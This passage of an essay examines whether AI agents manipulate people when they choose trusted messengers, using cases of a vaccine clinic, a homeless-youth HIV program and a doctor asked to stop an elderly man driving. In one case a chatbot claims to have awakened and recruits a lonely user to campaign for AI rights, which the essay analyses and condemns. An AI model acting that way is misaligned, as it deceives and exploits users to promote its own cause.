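The assistant's reason, "He is more likely to stop," still needs some care because it doesn't show whether the doctor's expertise or authority would make him stop. *Driving Cessation* cites earlier research in which caregivers thought physicians should take the lead because of their authority and expertise. Expertise is a reason to believe a doctor about eyesight and reaction times, but authority may only make the doctor hard to contradict.

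Published advice mostly supports going to the doctor. Dickerson, Stapleton and colleagues (2024), in *A Systematic Review of Effective Interventions and Strategies to Support the Transition*, found studies recommending that health professionals, rather than families, start the conversation about stopping driving well before a crisis. Eight of the nine papers on strategy recommended involving several people, typically the driver, a relative and a professional. The evidence is limited, though, because those nine papers relied on surveys, interviews and focus groups, and the review found only three controlled studies of programs to help people stop driving, all with serious weaknesses.

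The best argument for having the daughter, rather than the doctor, talk to her father about his driving is that he might stop seeing the doctor over it. Some primary care doctors in *Consultations on driving in people with cognitive impairment in primary care* worried that patients who "fired" them might go without treatment for dementia and other conditions. Family advice can also be persuasive. *Prevention of road crashes in older adults* cites research in which older drivers with more family support were more likely to stop when they needed to. The daughter has also seen her father drive, and the doctor probably hasn't.

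*Can Automated Vehicles Be Useful to Persons Living With Dementia?* points out that people with dementia who stop driving too early may suffer the resulting health effects sooner than necessary, while stopping too late can lead to injury or death. An assistant that has heard only one side of a family argument can't know which mistake is more likely here.

The AI system should therefore have asked the doctor to assess the father, not to tell him to stop driving. It should also have given the daughter its reason and more than one option: "A doctor can test his eyesight and reactions, and you can describe what you've seen. You could tell him you're worried, and offer to go to the appointment with him." He would then know from the start why the doctor was asking.

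Dickerson and colleagues also describe ways to give drivers "ownership" of the decision, such as having them monitor their own driving and repeat back what everyone has agreed. These methods are fair if the father's answers can change the outcome. If the doctor has already decided, they make an order feel like a choice, and the doctor should give the order and explain it instead.

### Peer leaders picked by an algorithm

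In the Los Angeles HIV trial, an algorithm picked young people experiencing homelessness as leaders who would talk to their friends about testing and condoms, and staff trained them openly. The leaders were real people with accurate information, and they knew who had trained them and why. Their friends had reason to listen, because the leaders had training in the subject and knew what life without stable housing was like.

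The algorithm fails one test because it didn't take into account whether the message was true. It maximized how many people would hear the message, so it would have picked the same leaders to spread a rumor. But this failure shouldn't decide a case alone, since a phone book doesn't distinguish true messages from false ones either. The software looked for people with the right contacts, not for people whom others found hard to refuse, and social workers took responsibility for what the leaders said.

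I don't think paying the leaders makes the program manipulative, because their pay didn't depend on what any friend did. A critic could still object to the fees, which are hard for someone without a home to turn down, and a friend who hears about condoms over lunch may not realize that the speaker has a paid role. Young people without homes are also used to having agencies make decisions about them. These concerns are a good reason for leaders to mention the program when they bring up the subject.

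The system could have done better by telling each leader why it chose them, such as "you know people whom nobody else on our list knows." It could also have given staff several groups of leaders with nearly the same expected reach, so that staff who knew the young people could avoid asking someone who was having a bad month.

### The clinic case as first described

In the original clinic case, the agent chose the pastor to get the most bookings, and nobody told the parents. Some of the pastor's advantage comes from gratitude, the agent would have made the same choice to promote a useless vitamin, and many parents would feel wronged if they learned that the deathbeds influenced the choice. Together, these failures make the choice manipulative, even though the pastor is real and the script may be entirely true.

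What the pastor knew affects who is to blame, but not that verdict. If the county misled the pastor about whose message it was, it manipulated the pastor as well. A pastor who knew everything and kept quiet shares responsibility for what happened to the parents.

The verdict would be different if the parents trusted the pastor mainly because the pastor had given them good health advice for years. Their trust would then be relevant to the claim, and the only remaining fault would be the failure to disclose. An auditor would need to find out why the parents trust the pastor before accusing anyone.

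Many people will reject the verdict for the simpler reason that the vaccine works and most of these parents would probably endorse booking on reflection. A parent whose baby is too young for the vaccine may think it frivolous to complain about how the county chose its speaker. This is a serious argument that the county was justified, but it is less convincing because the county didn't need to hide anything.

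The agent compared only single speakers and missed an obvious alternative, which was to send the nurse and the pastor together. The pastor could have introduced the nurse and talked about Saturday hours and rides, and the nurse could have answered questions about side effects, so each would have spoken about something they knew. The agent should also have given the county all its options, with the predicted bookings and the reason for each prediction. An official would then have received the reason "Parents find the pastor hard to refuse" before it affected anyone.

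### The clinic case with everyone told

Now suppose the pastor gets the agent's full letter, checks the script with a pediatrician and agrees to speak. A week before the talk, the county writes to tell the parents that its AI picked the pastor, partly because the pastor has helped many of them through illness. The parents book from home, so the pastor can't see which of them do.

This is fair persuasion, even though the agent chose exactly as before. It would still have picked the pastor to sell vitamins, but the pastor would have had the chance to check them and refuse. The parents can also take their gratitude into account. They can write back and complain, so nobody has to guess whether they would feel wronged.

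Someone who thinks manipulation means not caring about people's reasons will say that the county is still manipulating parents and has only been honest about it. This objection has some merit. A mother who can't bear to disappoint the pastor will still feel that way after reading a letter, and booking from home helps only if she believes the pastor will never ask. If most of the extra bookings came from parents like her, I would change the verdict.

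The agent could reduce this problem by letting the parents choose the messenger. The county's letter could offer the pastor's talk, an evening with the nurse, or a phone call with a doctor none of the parents have met. A parent who finds the pastor hard to refuse could then hear the case from someone else. The county would also learn whom the parents want to hear from, which the agent had only tried to predict.

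### The user who campaigns for a chatbot

A man has been talking to a chatbot late at night for several weeks. It tells him that it has awakened, that people like him are the only ones who understand, and that others need to hear about it. He starts posting its manifestos on a forum and asking people to support rights for AI. The case follows the pattern of the "spiral" personas, but doesn't cover users who began by pasting in a prompt that asked for such a persona.

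The chatbot manipulated him. It stated as fact something no one had established, and it used his wish to be understood, which has no bearing on whether a chatbot is conscious. He knows whose words he is posting, so he isn't an unwitting messenger in the usual sense. But only the chatbot that was recruiting him explained the cause to him. He also may not know that other people's chatbots have been producing very similar speeches, and learning this might upset him a good deal.

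The forum's readers are in a better position. If he labels the manifestos as the chatbot's work, readers know the source and can ignore them, as most forums did. He is the main victim, even though he delivers the messages.

His friends might say in his defense that adults are allowed to take up strange causes. He may have cared about animal rights for years and seen this as the next step, and he might be right that some AI systems deserve protection. Calling him manipulated could be a polite way of not listening to him. But the verdict is about what the chatbot did, and he could have reached the same view fairly. If he had asked the chatbot to play an awakened machine, or had steered it there himself, I would blame it much less, because they would have produced the result together.

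When he asked the chatbot whether it was conscious, it should have told him how uncertain the answer is and that other chatbots talk in much the same way. It shouldn't have asked him to recruit anyone. Askell and colleagues want Claude to be wary of promoting its own views, because it talks to so many people that a small push could have an outsized effect on society. If he still wanted to campaign, the chatbot could have helped him make the case in his own words and suggested he show it to someone likely to disagree.

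### Would human campaigners pass?

People who run campaigns might reply that they would fail the tests on this list every week. They send the popular coach to talk to the team without explaining why they chose that person, and they would do the same for a cause that turned out to be mistaken.

Lee and Cheng, in *Assessing the TARES as an Ethical Model for Antismoking Ads*, applied the TARES test, a demanding list of ethical criteria, to 826 American television ads against smoking. The ads generally scored highly, which is useful evidence that a campaign can be ethical and still try to persuade. But Lee and Cheng judged the content of the ads, which wouldn't reveal whether an agency had picked an actor because teenagers found him hard to ignore.

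Another reason most ordinary campaigning would pass the tests on the list is that the coach is a real person who knows who is asking and can say no. If the team trusts the coach about sleep and food, and wouldn't mind learning why the coach was the one talking, the only remaining failure is that the organizers would have sent the coach anyway, which isn't enough to fail the campaign. Some human senders rightly fail, such as drug companies that sorted doctors by how far the doctors agreed with them.

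There are also reasons to hold AI systems to a higher standard than people. Askell and colleagues ask Claude not to tell even the white lies that many people find acceptable, partly because people increasingly need to be able to trust what AI systems tell them. They add that Claude deals with so many people that one dishonest act, even if it seems right at the time, can damage trust in everything it says later. AI systems also have greater reach when choosing messengers. A campaign manager might know twenty people who could speak, while an agent can rank 5,000 and predict who would give in to each. A manager who buys software to do the same should face the same questions, because the concern is about the search.

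### When a true message goes unheard

The more troubling objection is that this care could lead to deaths. If disclosure reduces the pastor's bookings by 120, as supposed earlier, a child whose parents were put off may catch measles.

Being strict doesn't usually require an agent to stay silent, however. After disclosure, the pastor still brings in 660 bookings, compared with 300 for the letter. An agent that avoided trusted messengers altogether to be safe would lose far more bookings than one that explained itself. Askell and colleagues similarly tell Claude never to treat an unhelpful response as automatically safe.

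That still leaves the 120. Suppose a rule let senders skip disclosure whenever they were sure of their message. A sender who is right would gain 120 good bookings. Suppose also that an informed pastor would always have caught a false message and refused to deliver it, so a sender who is wrong causes 780 bad bookings by keeping quiet. If a bad booking does as much harm as a good one does good, and *q* is the share of confident senders who are wrong, the rule helps overall only if:

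120 × (1 − *q*) > 780 × *q*

This holds when *q* is below about 13%. If informed pastors would catch only half of the false messages, the limit rises to about 21%.

A health department recommending the measles vaccine is wrong far less often than that. On these numbers alone it should not disclose, and anyone who wants it to must accept that some children may catch measles as a result. But the same rule would apply to everyone who feels sure, including the vitamin seller, and an agent told to raise bookings has no reason to check whether its message is right. Someone other than the sender would have to decide who qualifies. The numbers also leave out how much parents would trust the next campaign if they found out.

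A county might answer that the parents would thank it later. OpenAI's October 2026 rules for its models address a version of this argument. Under the passage Mowshowitz quotes, a model may help users think about what they would want on reflection, but it may not treat its prediction of their eventual decision as a decision they have already made. The parents aren't the agent's users, but they seem to deserve no less respect than the official who entered the target.

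In an emergency, the agent can leave some of the explanation until later. If a river is going to flood a valley tonight, the agent should show the river readings to the fire chief, whom everyone knows, and then ask the chief to make the calls. The chief can say, "The county's AI asked me to call you, and I've checked the river myself," in a few seconds. The agent can wait until morning to explain how it ranked the possible callers.
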